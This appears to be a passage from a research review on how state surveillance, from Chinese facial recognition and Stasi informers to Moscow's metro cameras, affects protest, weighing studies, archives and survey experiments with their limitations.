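Weibo was also losing popularity. The number of protests in Zhang and Pan's dataset fell after 2013, but when they adjusted for the decline in Weibo's use, protest was roughly steady until 2017. Wickedonna's count rose from 2013 to 2016. The two largest sources therefore show different trends in protest during the years when surveillance was spreading. Comparing cities within the same year avoids part of this problem, but only if Weibo's popularity fell at a similar rate everywhere.

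In June 2016 the authorities detained the two activists who compiled the Wickedonna data. The Weibo dataset also contains almost nothing from Tibet and parts of Xinjiang, where controls are strictest, so the studies that use it provide little evidence about the places where surveillance is most intense.

### What a contract shows

Most of these studies infer a city's surveillance from its purchases. ChinaFile examined about 76,000 Chinese procurement notices issued between 2004 and 2020 and warned that purchases do not reliably show what officials install or how well they use it. Many notices were for technology to connect systems that could not share data, which ChinaFile took as a sign that Chinese surveillance was still fragmented and unfinished. A city that never installs its equipment will look as well equipped as one that uses it every day, which would usually make the effect of surveillance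 seem smaller than it is.

Some of the 28,023 police contracts were probably for something other than facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues identified facial recognition contracts by the firm that won them, and their list of firms includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, which also sells ordinary cameras. ChinaFile found the phrase "human face" in only about 350 of the contract awards it examined from 2018 and 470 from 2019, though a contract can involve facial recognition without using those words.

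The Weibo protest data end in June 2017, but ChinaFile's figures show surveillance purchases peaking in 2018 and 2019. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* therefore describes an early period when few cities had much facial recognition, and those that did may have been unusual. Police can now buy far better software, including language models that read complaints and chat messages, and none of these studies measures its effect.

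### Evidence from outside China

All of the studies above come from China, where circumstances are unusual. Police there can combine facial recognition with a national identity system, and a grid worker can visit anyone the software flags. A government that buys the same cameras but lacks the staff may get a much weaker effect, as the Shreveport police did when they ran short of people to patrol the blocks on their maps.

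Xu thinks the argument about targeted repression applies elsewhere, and gives the example of Venezuela in 2004. The government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them to officials in a simple computer program. Economists later found that the earnings of people identified as Chávez's opponents fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. The state needed only officials willing to act on a list of opponents, and used no cameras or prediction.

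Chinese government purchases of surveillance AI may also make the technology cheaper or better for other governments. Beraja and colleagues found that after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 49 percent more software over two years, including products for shops and other businesses. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. They did not study whether the exported systems reduced protest abroad.

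### Fear, removal or silence

Fewer recorded protests could mean that surveillance frightens people in general, that police use it to find and stop organisers, or that people still protest but fewer reports get through.

General fear of being watched does not fit the results well. If it were the main cause, cities with more cameras should have had fewer protests even without facial recognition, but two of the three studies that tested this found no reliable reduction. The effect within 200 metres looks like deterrence, but it seems to change where people protest more than whether they do. Facial recognition might still deter people by making them expect a visit from the police. In a 2019 online survey cited by ChinaFile, 57 percent of respondents worried that the technology could track their movements.

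The evidence that police remove organisers is more direct. Xu found more arrests of the kind of people who organise protests, and *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* attributes the link between facial recognition and fewer protests to police reaching organisers early. But that paper infers early intervention from the pattern of protests, and Xu measured arrests but not protests. Guo's interviews suggest that much early intervention is milder than arrest, such as a visit, a promise to look into unpaid wages, or a warning. If the wages are then paid, the protest disappears because the grievance has gone, and the cost of dissent may not have changed.

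Less reporting probably accounts for part of the decline in protest, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. Facial recognition was associated with less unrest when it was used by the police but not when it was used in hospitals and schools, and protest also fell where cities tracked their own workers. Less reporting could still explain these patterns, because cities that are serious about preventing protest may use police facial recognition, track their workers and censor more as well. Most likely, surveillance reduced protest in Chinese cities mainly by helping officials deal with particular people, and the published estimates overstate the reduction by an unknown amount.

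Researchers could use existing data to separate these explanations better. The political prisoner database records when and where the police detained people, and the Weibo dataset gives the day and the county or prefecture of each protest until mid-2017. If removing organisers matters more, detentions in a county should rise before protests fall, and protests should fall most where police had detained the most organisers. If fear matters more, protests should fall as soon as residents learn about the new system, even where the police have not detained anyone.

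## Secret-police archives and the long-run effects of surveillance

The Chinese police presumably know whom they warned or detained before each protest that never took place, but outsiders cannot read their files. Researchers can read the files of three older forces: the Stasi (East Germany's Ministry for State Security), communist Poland's secret police and Guatemala's National Police. None of them had facial recognition software, but their records show what officers did in secret, and enough time has passed to trace some of the effects over decades. The files are open only because those forces no longer exist, so researchers can learn little from them about regimes that surveillance has kept in power.

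### East Germany's informers

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, roughly one for every 120 East Germans. Informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open force, such as spreading a damaging story about a critic or keeping a student out of university.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how Stasi surveillance affected people after the East German regime had gone. As with cameras in China, police recruit informers where they expect trouble, so simply comparing counties would mislead. The paper therefore compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws, because the districts that replaced the old provinces in 1952 had no power to make their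 own, and they often had a shared history. But they answered to different Stasi district offices, which decided for themselves how to secure their territory, and some offices recruited far more informers than others.

Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours. They used only the part of each county's informer numbers that they could predict from the rest of its district, so that a county with many informers for some local reason, such as unrest at a factory, would not distort the result. They assigned people to the county where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell and followed them through a household survey, even if they later moved. The table gives the estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 residents (one standard deviation). The average was 38 per 10,000.

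| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Years of education | 0.28 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |

Turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to see their files, so the shock of reading them probably did not cause the damage. The effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under surveillance.

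These estimates depend heavily on comparing neighbouring counties. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more than others did. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi put more informers where civic life was stronger, which is plausible because it worried about people organising. They also found that the neighbouring counties had been similar in the 1920s and 1930s on measures such as turnout and unemployment. But the difference in informers was only modestly larger between neighbours in different districts (about 15 per 10,000 people) than between neighbours in the same district (about 12). They also calculate that the Stasi could account for up to half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This is much more speculative, because every county had informers and they had to estimate what life would have been like without any.

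The study measures things that organisers need, such as trust in strangers and interest in politics, rather than protest itself. If surveillance reduced these, it made organising harder, and part of that effect lasted for years after the Stasi lost the power to arrest anyone.

### Polish priests and strikes

Surveillance may have increased protest in communist Poland, though the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected a study they had published in 2022. They had counted the secret-police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region, between 1945 and 1989, and only 49 municipalities ever had one. The officers ran the informers, so their number indicates the size of the local network. Hager and Krakowski then counted 276 strikes from 1980 to 1986 by Solidarność, the independent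 trade union movement that eventually brought down the government. When they compared each municipality with itself over time, each additional officer was associated with about 0.16 standard deviations more strikes.

Officers may have gone where strikes were likely, so Hager and Krakowski looked for something that had brought surveillance to a place for unrelated reasons, and chose compromised priests. From the late 1940s the secret police blackmailed or persuaded some Catholic priests to inform on parishioners and help recruit other informers. The Church, which opposed the regime, assigned priests mostly to fill vacancies and could not easily tell which of them would give in. A town could therefore end up with more surveillance by chance. If such towns later had more strikes, surveillance would be a likely reason.

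In the 2022 version, each extra officer predicted from the priests was associated with 0.154 standard deviations more strikes. But Hager and Krakowski had adjusted for differences between towns, such as wealth and industry, in only one of the calculation's two stages. When they adjusted for them in both, the effect fell to 0.038, with a margin of error running from a slight fall in strikes to an increase of about 0.14. The corrected estimate therefore doesn't show whether extra officers raised or lowered the number of strikes. The correction doesn't affect the year-by-year comparison, but that comparison may reflect police being sent where strikes had already happened, since a steelworks that struck in 1980 was an obvious place to send more police in 1981.

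The other finding still held after the correction. Towns with more officers produced more during *Subbotnik*, unpaid Saturday work that was voluntary only in name. Many Poles resisted it by signing the attendance list and doing nothing. Hager and Krakowski think that Solidarność discouraged this kind of sabotage to avoid giving the government an excuse to use force. That explanation does not fit the dates well, because the Saturday records cover 1975 to 1979 and Solidarność formed in 1980. Fear of the local officer seems a simpler explanation, but Hager and Krakowski doubt it, partly because their interviewees did not mention fear.

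Interviews and 62 written testimonies provide most of the evidence on why surveillance might cause protest. Dissidents most often linked surveillance with anger. It also made people suspect one another, which gave those who were not informers a reason to prove their loyalty. For example, Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977 without knowing that it sheltered an opposition group, whose members took him for a police agent. They accepted him after he joined a public hunger strike.

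However, nearly all of this testimony comes from people who became dissidents. Those whom the police frightened away from dissent had less reason to write memoirs. One of them, Janusz Wiśniewski, appears in other people's recollections. He stopped working for the union after his first encounters with the secret police.

### Guatemala's police files

The Guatemalan archive holds about ten million documents, written by police who never expected the public to see them. University of Oregon Libraries' *Guatemala's National Police Historical Archive* describes a surveillance photograph of a student demonstration on 20 September 1978. A cross on the photograph marks the 23-year-old student leader, Oliverio Castañeda de León, whom gunmen killed a month later.

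*Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan, 2016) draws on more than 300,000 documents from the two Guatemalan police offices that handled almost all political matters. Sullivan used them to record political events in each municipality for every month from 1975 to 1985. He separated repression of clandestine organising, such as secret meetings, training and fundraising, from repression of open challenges. Because Guatemala was in a civil war, the open challenges included kidnappings and armed attacks as well as marches and strikes.

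Here too, police repressed people where they expected trouble. Sullivan therefore used the changes in repression that followed reporting by human rights groups as a rough substitute for an experiment. When these groups had documented a larger share of the recent abuses in a municipality, the government had a reason to change its tactics there, regardless of what local dissidents were doing.

Repressing two acts of clandestine organising was followed by about one fewer open challenge, while repressing one open challenge was followed by about four more. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Sullivan concedes that the precise effect of the human rights reports on repression is unclear, since it changes sign from one month to the next. One version of the calculation gives 17 extra challenges instead of four. The coding rules also list battles, brawls and raids under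 both repression and open challenge, so a continuing local war might look like repression provoking dissent. But ordinary regressions that do not use the human rights reports show the same pattern.

The effects of repression also depended on the strength of the local state, for which Sullivan used literacy as a proxy. In more literate municipalities, repressing clandestine organising reduced later challenges, and repressing open challenges did not clearly provoke more. In less literate ones, repressing clandestine organising had no detectable effect, and repressing open challenges provoked more. Pre-emptive enforcement therefore seems to have worked only where the state already knew a good deal about its people.

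Liu and Sullivan, in *And the Heat Goes On*, compared Guatemalan districts that the 1976 earthquake had damaged to different degrees. Where the earthquake did the most damage to local infrastructure, the police lost much of their ability to watch new movements and predict their actions. They turned to violence against dissent that was already visible, and the violence declined as the state rebuilt. In this case, preventive and reactive repression were substitutes.

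### Why the results differ

The three studies could all be right, because they measure different things. One measures attitudes after a regime had ended, one measures strikes while a regime was in power, and one measures month-by-month conflict, most of it violent. Still, surveillance seems to have weakened civic life in one country and perhaps provoked protest in another, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

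Awareness of surveillance alone cannot explain the difference. Hager and Krakowski think surveillance has to be fairly open to cause anger, since people cannot resent surveillance they have not noticed. But East Germans had noticed it too. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues report that most citizens had direct contact with the Stasi several times in their lives, and people in districts with more informers later made more requests to see their files.

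The removal of organisers explains the Guatemalan findings better than the European ones. The Guatemalan authorities killed and abducted people, leaving fewer to hold meetings. In East Germany, Lichter and colleagues found about the same damage to trust after accounting for political arrests, and the Polish link between officers and strikes also held after a similar check. Arrests may even have helped the East German opposition. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, argue that political imprisonment makes a first protest more likely through its effects on the prisoners and on everyone else. In Granovetter's square, detaining the person who would go first stops the crowd, unless prisoners come out readier to act or their arrest makes somebody else willing to start.

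Both reactions can occur within one organisation. In *The rebel alliance strikes back*, Sullivan and Davenport (2017) studied the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist group in the United States. Members who had personally experienced repression took part more afterwards, while those who had not experienced it withdrew. A historian could therefore find anger in interviews with the first group but signs of fear in attendance counts.

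The outcome probably depends on whether the angry members have an organisation that can bring other people out. About 26 percent of Upper Silesians belonged to Solidarność in 1981, while East Germans had no comparable independent union. Hager and Krakowski accept that without Solidarność the anger might have produced only a few spontaneous protests. Thomson (2021), in *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition*, makes a similar argument about imperial Germany's law against socialists. Repressing the party's leaders hampered its campaigning and deterred supporters, but its organisation could adapt in the medium term.

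Surviving networks are the explanation that best fits these cases, but nobody has tested it by comparing similar places with stronger and weaker networks. East Germany is also hard to explain this way, because crowds there helped bring down the government in 1989 even though the density of informers had been stable throughout the decade.

### Informers and software

Stasi officers had to spend time choosing each informer and meeting them regularly in secret, and the officers' effort depended on their own career prospects. Thomson's *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression* links the Polish secret police's capacity for surveillance to officers' hopes of promotion. Software that reads messages and maps contacts does much of the same work with far fewer people. The Guatemalan state knew too little about its less literate municipalities to act against organising there. Such software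 could let a government act in places like these.

Software may damage trust between people less than informers did. An informer was often a friend or colleague, so East Germans had reason to doubt the people they knew. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less of this damage, though it could still reduce trust in institutions. The difference may be small for organisers who use group chats, because police who get into one member's phone can read what everyone wrote, and the others will wonder whose phone it was.

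Hager and Krakowski cautiously suggest that digital surveillance is less likely to provoke protest than secret-police surveillance was in Poland, because it is harder to see, does not set neighbours against each other, and can be escaped by staying offline. Staying offline is no longer an escape where police use facial recognition in the streets. Whether the surveillance stays hard to see depends on how the police use what they learn, since a warning visit reveals that somebody has been watching.

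People could also catch informers, or win them over. The Church removed priests it discovered were working for the police. In 1989 Polish students spotted an agent secretly photographing a conference, handed over a card with the names and pictures of their association's members, and showed the agent out. An informer could warn a friend or leave things out of a report. Software would not do either out of friendship, although the officers who act on its alerts could.

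Members of a student association at the university in Katowice put their names on notice boards, reasoning that this would make it harder for the police to conspire against them. Secret-police briefs recorded a considerable drop in informers' reports. Openness made informers less useful because their job was to find out what people were hiding. The same openness would be much riskier under a government that could use software to block the bank account or travel of everyone on the notice board.

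## Surveys and experiments on willingness to join a protest

Studies of whole cities cannot easily show whether surveillance frightens people away from protests or helps police detain organisers. But researchers can also question individuals and randomly vary what each person knows about who is watching or who else is going. Such experiments test whether people's beliefs about a protest affect their decision to join it, as threshold models assume.

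### A complaint about a dormitory

Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes a March 2019 experiment with 539 students at two universities in north and west China. The students read that their university was moving them from a new hall to one of its oldest, without consulting them or lowering the rent. They could complain to the Ministry of Education through an anonymous online mailbox. The more students complained, the more likely they were to succeed, but the university might interrogate anyone it identified or put a demerit on their record.

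Each student then read one of three endings. In one, the university had no way of knowing who complained. In another, it had promised benefits to some students in the hall, who would secretly report the names. In the third, it could identify people through its internet servers. Most students answered the same questions before and after reading the ending, so Xu could measure how much their answers changed. The table shows the effect of each kind of surveillance compared with guaranteed anonymity.

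| Question | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of online monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to complain (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −0.3 |
| Share of the hall expected to complain | 44% | −18 points | −16 points |

Online monitoring deterred students at least as well as informers did, and did less to reduce their trust in the university and their approval of it. Xu's explanation is that people react strongly to signs of another person watching them and to the thought that a friend might inform on them, and online monitoring involves neither.

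The two endings differ in more than technology, however, because the informers take rewards for betraying their neighbours. Students might have been just as angry if the university had paid a technician to read their messages. The type of protest matters too, as people seem to give up mainly the acts that the watcher can see. Xu points out that people can hide an online complaint from their roommates but not from the network, which may be why informers had little effect on willingness to complain online. Online monitoring had no effect on students' willingness to grumble to one another in person.

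The experiment also compares surveillance to a promise of anonymity, which few Chinese students can expect in real life. Adding a camera to a city that already has thousands would probably change behaviour less.

Xu looked for the same pattern outside the university. On 12 August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and censorship on Weibo rose about tenfold. A national survey happened to be under way at the time. Internet users interviewed in the two weeks after the explosions were less likely than those interviewed in the two weeks before to think that the law protected public criticism of the government, and more likely to think that officials obstructed petitions. Each answer shifted by about 0.7 on a five-point scale, while trust in other people did not clearly change.

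This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Only about 470 people answered each of the political questions, and the results depend on the period chosen. With one week on either side instead of two, the fall in confidence in free speech disappears and the fall for petitions grows to 2 points, which is implausibly large on that scale. Approval of the government also fell, which Xu attributes to the disaster. The disaster could also have reduced people's confidence in their right to complain.

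### How much surveillance people accept

If digital monitoring angers people less, a government can expand it with less risk of the backlash that Hager and Krakowski describe in Poland. Surveys suggest that many people accept it. Karpa and Rochlitz surveyed 3,124 people in Kazakhstan in March 2025, and 78 percent approved of software that helps to govern, such as the systems that China exports. Telling respondents that a government could use such systems for political control reduced support by only 5.9 percent, compared with 25 percent in a similar survey in Russia in October 2022.

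The Russian figure suggests that people's acceptance of surveillance depends partly on what they think it is for. Chen and Zhan (2025) apply the same idea to Chinese opinion in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* In their account, people weigh risks against benefits, considering both how intrusive the monitoring is and what they believe the state intends. On this view, people see digital surveillance as harmless only until they learn its purpose.

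*We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes a survey that Karpa and Rochlitz ran in late 2022. They asked Americans about a hypothetical platform combining facial recognition, video and government databases, and told some respondents that it could identify people who had "participated in an unauthorized political protest". Karpa argues that the scenario has since become real, because immigration agents now scan faces in the field with an app. The survey measured support for the system, which may not predict willingness to protest, since even supporters may stay away from a march because of facial recognition and opponents may march anyway.

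### Hong Kong, 1 July 2016

For years, supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In 2003 about half a million people took part, and the government withdrew a security bill. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 march to test how people's expectations of turnout affect their own decision to go.

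1. A week before the march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go. They also asked them to guess how many of the other students in the study planned to go and how many actually would, and paid for accurate guesses about both.
2. On the day before the march, they told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students the true share who planned to go, which was 17 percent. Everyone then guessed again how many would actually attend.
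3. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

In all, 1,234 students completed every stage. Some had guessed below the 17 percent figure and others above it, so the same message raised some students' expectations and lowered others'.

| Student's first guess | Told the true figure? | Turnout then expected among the students | Students who marched |
|---|---|---|---|
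| Below 17% | No | 8% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 13% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 28% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 19% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the other students planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that a student's chance of going fell by about half a percentage point for each additional percentage point of turnout the student expected, though they warn against taking that figure too literally.

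Only 37 of the students marched, so the percentages are based on small numbers. If three more of the 113 students in the third row had gone, the difference between the last two rows would no longer be statistically significant. Still, the effect is in the same direction in both independent halves of the sample. Students trying to please the researchers would have reported the opposite, since hearing that marching was popular would have encouraged them to say they had gone.

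### Why a bigger crowd can keep people at home

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations and describe the evidence for each as suggestive. One is that a march needs a certain size to impress the government, so people who think enough others are going can stay home without harming the cause. Consistent with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics.

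Another is fear. The students believed a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Each person is less likely to be arrested in a larger crowd, but if the government tolerates small marches and attacks big ones, a small march can be safer.

People may also march to show what kind of person they are, and marching shows more commitment when few others do. Among students who guessed too high and then marched, those who had learned the true figure had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than marchers in the control group. In a survey of people who went to the 2017 march, 27 of 59 said they went because being politically active was an important part of their identity.

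In a threshold model, expecting a smaller crowd can make someone stay home but never make them go. Suppose instead that a square has 100 people who each go only if they expect fewer than 30 others. They all go if they believe nobody else is coming, and they all stay home if they believe everybody is. Once they have learned what to expect, turnout will settle at about 30. A government cannot keep these people home by spreading the word that the protest will fail, but the crowd will never grow large enough to bring the government down. Such protesters can keep a movement alive between its large protests.

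The experiment therefore weakens the claim that dissent collapses once people expect few others, but does not refute it, because the students whose expectations fell still thought that about 19 percent of the group would go. Cantoni and colleagues also think the result applies mainly to long-running movements under governments that allow some protest. Where all protest is illegal, a crackdown is almost certain whatever the size of the crowd, so a larger crowd mainly spreads the risk, and people can again be expected to wait for others. Hong Kong has moved in that direction since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and the annual march has stopped.

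If police could identify and punish everyone in the square, people would have less reason to wait for others to join, but only because a large crowd would no longer be safer than a small one.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Xu's students also revised their expectations about others, but with the opposite result. Xu estimated that lower trust explained almost none of the fall in willingness to complain, while lower expected turnout explained a significant part. This suggests that surveillance deters people partly by leading them to expect that fewer others will take part.

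But Xu randomly varied only the surveillance, not students' expectations about others. Students who have decided not to complain may assume that others feel the same, so their decisions may shape their expectations. Cantoni and colleagues varied information about turnout, so their evidence on whether expectations affect participation is stronger.

The settings also differ. In the questionnaire, Xu told students that complaints were more likely to succeed if there were more of them. Xu also warned them of punishment, but didn't suggest that it would become more likely as numbers grew. Threshold models should work under these conditions. In Hong Kong, however, students had to consider that a large march might bring out the riot police.

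Pre-emptive enforcement usually changes both the likely turnout and the perceived risk of arrest. Arresting organisers on the eve of a march, for example, makes the likely crowd smaller and also shows everyone that police are making arrests. The Hong Kong result concerns only the change in likely turnout. Some committed people may go because they feel needed, while many more may stay at home out of fear, and neither experiment shows which effect is larger.

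### Silence in Kazakhstan

Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) reports the experiment with the sample closest to a national population. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan completed an online survey, less than two years after mass protests there ended in thousands of arrests and hundreds of deaths. Some respondents first read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, others read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. All then answered questions about whether it was justified to take part in protests for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine.

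The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the protest question. In the control group, 28.6 percent declined to answer that question, and the reminder raised this by about 4 points. The share who called protest justified fell from 32.3 to about 29.8 percent, and the share who called it unjustified fell by 1.4 points. The reminder mostly made people less willing to answer, which a pollster who ignored the refusals would mistake for a slight drop in support for protest.

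Promising encryption made no difference. Karpa suggests that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it. Respondents may also have doubted the promise, which came from a stranger on the internet.

The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Those who followed foreign media were otherwise more willing to answer, so they had more to hold back. Xu argues that because students protest more than most people, anything that deters them should deter everyone else even more. The Kazakh result casts doubt on this, since the people who spoke most freely also reacted most to the reminder. Many of the others may already have been keeping quiet.

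A few sentences on a screen produced an effect of 3 or 4 points, even though nobody threatened the respondents. Respondents could also refuse to answer without losing anything, whereas people who miss a march over unpaid wages may lose the wages.

### Fear and conformity

Karpa's reminder had a chilling effect because it deterred people from something lawful, expressing an opinion in a survey. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found another chilling effect in 2016. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell, and the longer-term trend in views changed too. Reading an encyclopedia is legal in the United States, and hardly anyone could have expected to go to prison for it.

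Lawyers have usually explained chilling effects as fear of punishment, in which people who are unsure where the legal line is stay well away from it. Penney argues in *Chilling Effects* that this explanation is too narrow. People who feel watched and are unsure how to behave look for what others seem to regard as normal, and do that. On this theory, surveillance makes people conform as well as keeping them silent, and it can do so without anyone threatening to punish them.

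If people stay away from protests mainly because they fear punishment, a credible promise that nobody will go to prison should bring them back. If they stay away mainly to conform, the promise may achieve little, because they still feel watched and still believe that decent citizens do not march. Conformity could also increase protest. In a university where everyone marches, students who feel watched by their friends may march for that reason alone.

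Existing evidence does not settle whether surveillance deters people because they fear punishment or because they follow what they take to be the norm. Xu's surveillance messages cut students' estimates of how many others would complain by more than a third, a large change in what they took to be normal. But all the students had already read that the university might punish anyone it identified, so being watched also meant risking punishment. In Kazakhstan the best-informed people reacted most, which looks more like a calculation of risk, because they knew which subjects were dangerous. In Hong Kong, students who learned that marching was more common than they had thought became less likely to go, so people do not always follow what they take to be the norm. But nobody had reminded those students that the state was watching, and Penney's theory concerns people who feel watched.

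Interviews show effects on people close to the target that these experiments miss. Stevens, Murray and colleagues (2023) spoke to Zimbabweans who had experienced state surveillance. They describe online monitoring that was hard to separate from human watchers, and damage beyond the individual, including weaker trust and a reduced ability among human rights defenders to organise. In Xu's experiment, by contrast, students faced either a server or an informer. If online monitoring and human watchers usually come together, digital surveillance may damage trust more than that experiment suggests.

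### Plans, honest answers and activists

People do not always do what they tell researchers they will do. In Hong Kong, about 17 percent of the students planned to march or thought they probably would, and 3 percent did. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that turnout may have been low partly because the march's planned leader, a bookseller whom mainland authorities had earlier detained, withdrew that morning out of fear for his safety. Xu measured only stated willingness, so the effect of surveillance on behaviour could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

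Respondents may also hide their opinions. To check for this, Cantoni and colleagues asked some students how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. If adding a sensitive statement raises the average count by 0.4, about 40 percent of people agree with it. When asked directly, 22 percent of students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the estimate from the list method was about 39 percent. The two methods gave similar results on independence and the Communist Party, so the students seem to have been fairly open about those subjects.

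Honest answers are harder to obtain in mainland China. Xu used paper questionnaires, had the survey staff stand back, and asked about a university instead of the state. Asking about a dormitory dispute makes it safer to be honest, but such a dispute may not motivate people as much as unpaid wages or a death in custody would. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which tested reactions to eight kinds of digital control among 4,507 people on the mainland, included questions designed to detect respondents who were hiding their views.

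People who start protests are the hardest to study. If one person in a thousand would organise a march, a survey of 5,000 would include about five of them, far too few to measure how they react to surveillance. Researchers can find activists at protests, as Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) did in the Netherlands for *Surveillance experiences of extinction rebellion activists and police*, but this misses people who have already given up. An average across a whole population would mostly reflect people who withdraw under repression, and would obscure the few who become more active, as some members of the Republic of New Africa did.

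## Documented uses against protesters, from Xinjiang to London

Surveys seldom reach the people whom police single out, but court files, leaked documents and interviews record what happened to some of them. For several countries, these sources show what data the software used, what prompted officials to act and what they did next. Only some of the cases are pre-emptive enforcement, in which police act on a forecast, for example by stopping someone because they might march tomorrow. Others are investigations of past offences, such as searching footage for someone who threw a stone, though police may use the same cameras and software for both.

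### Detentions in the Moscow metro

Moscow's police have used facial recognition in both ways. In 2017 the city announced a network of 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them linked to facial recognition. The metro has its own system, Sfera, which the city introduced as a quicker way to pay fares, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*.

At first, Russian police mostly looked for people who had already protested. *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023), a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases, found that the cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021 after anti-government demonstrations. In the usual method, described in Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, the city's technology department supplied the footage and officers sometimes compared it with passport photos. Of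 153 people who appealed against a guilty verdict, about 90 percent lost.

In 2021, Russian police sometimes stopped people before they reached a protest. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) reports that in January officers stopped Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro on his way to a rally and told him that a "Face-ID" system had picked him out. This became a regular practice after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, quotes court papers that describe the steps.

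1. Officials put a person on a Sfera watch list. Those on it included people with earlier fines for protesting or for "discrediting" the army. One man's entry began at 16:59 on 21 September 2022, the day Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation.
2. The person enters a metro station and a camera matches the face.
3. An operator alerts officers in the station. The alert about the same man came at 19:44 on 30 September, and officers had stopped him on the platform by 19:46.
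4. Officers take the person to a police room and check their record. One court paper records only a spoken reprimand and a warning against future offences.

OVD-Info knew of 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters by August 2023 and classed 141 of them as preventive. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* breaks those 141 down by date:

| Date in 2022 | Occasion | Detentions |
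|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Victory Day | 37 |
| 12 June | Russia's national day | 43 |
| 22 August | Flag Day | 41 |
| 22 September | Day after the mobilisation order | 9 |
| Other dates | Including the annexation of Ukrainian territory on 30 September | 11 |

Police seem to have made most of these detentions because of the date. According to OVD-Info, they stopped people on holidays and other "dangerous" days whether or not anyone had planned a protest. A facial recognition match at a ticket gate was enough for police to stop someone.

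In April 2022 Sergei Pinchuk, a 27-year-old courier, stood alone in front of the Kremlin with a sign against the war, and a court fined him. On 9 May, seconds after he entered the metro, an officer approached him with a device that showed about ten photos of him. At the police station a detective grabbed him by the neck and threatened him with years in prison and trouble for his family. People who protest alone are like the person who goes first in Granovetter's square, and police already have a list of them in the records of past protest fines.

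Alexander Zharov, a civil rights activist, told Reuters that police had detained him in the metro on all three holidays in the table. The figure of 141 is therefore probably the number of detentions, and the number of people detained is smaller. Both Zharov and Pinchuk have since left Russia.

The evidence that Russian police used facial recognition to detain people is strong. Officers described the alerts in court, and 28 of the 29 people Reuters interviewed said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. There is far less evidence that the detentions prevented anything, since nobody knows whether any of the 43 people held on Russia's national day meant to protest.

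A journalist named Ivanov, who had no outstanding fines and had not recently protested, spent several hours in custody after Sfera flagged him, and the officers did not know why. According to the International Press Institute, his news outlet found that Sfera had matched him to a photo the outlet had posted on Telegram after police released him from an earlier detention. He had been covering an anti-war demonstration when they detained him that time.

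Moscow police have also reportedly used the system against men contesting conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports a rights group's account of a 19-year-old who was contesting his draft order when police detained him in the metro. They took him to a conscription centre that reportedly held about 20 other young men in the same position. Appealing to a court is lawful, so police were acting against people who had objected through official channels.

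### Xinjiang's flagging platform

Xinjiang, in western China, is home to 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs. In July 2009, riots there killed hundreds of people. Engineers who worked for the regional government told the Associated Press that officials blamed the police for missing the danger signs (Kang, 2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*). The officials decided to combine data from banks, railways and phone companies in one place.

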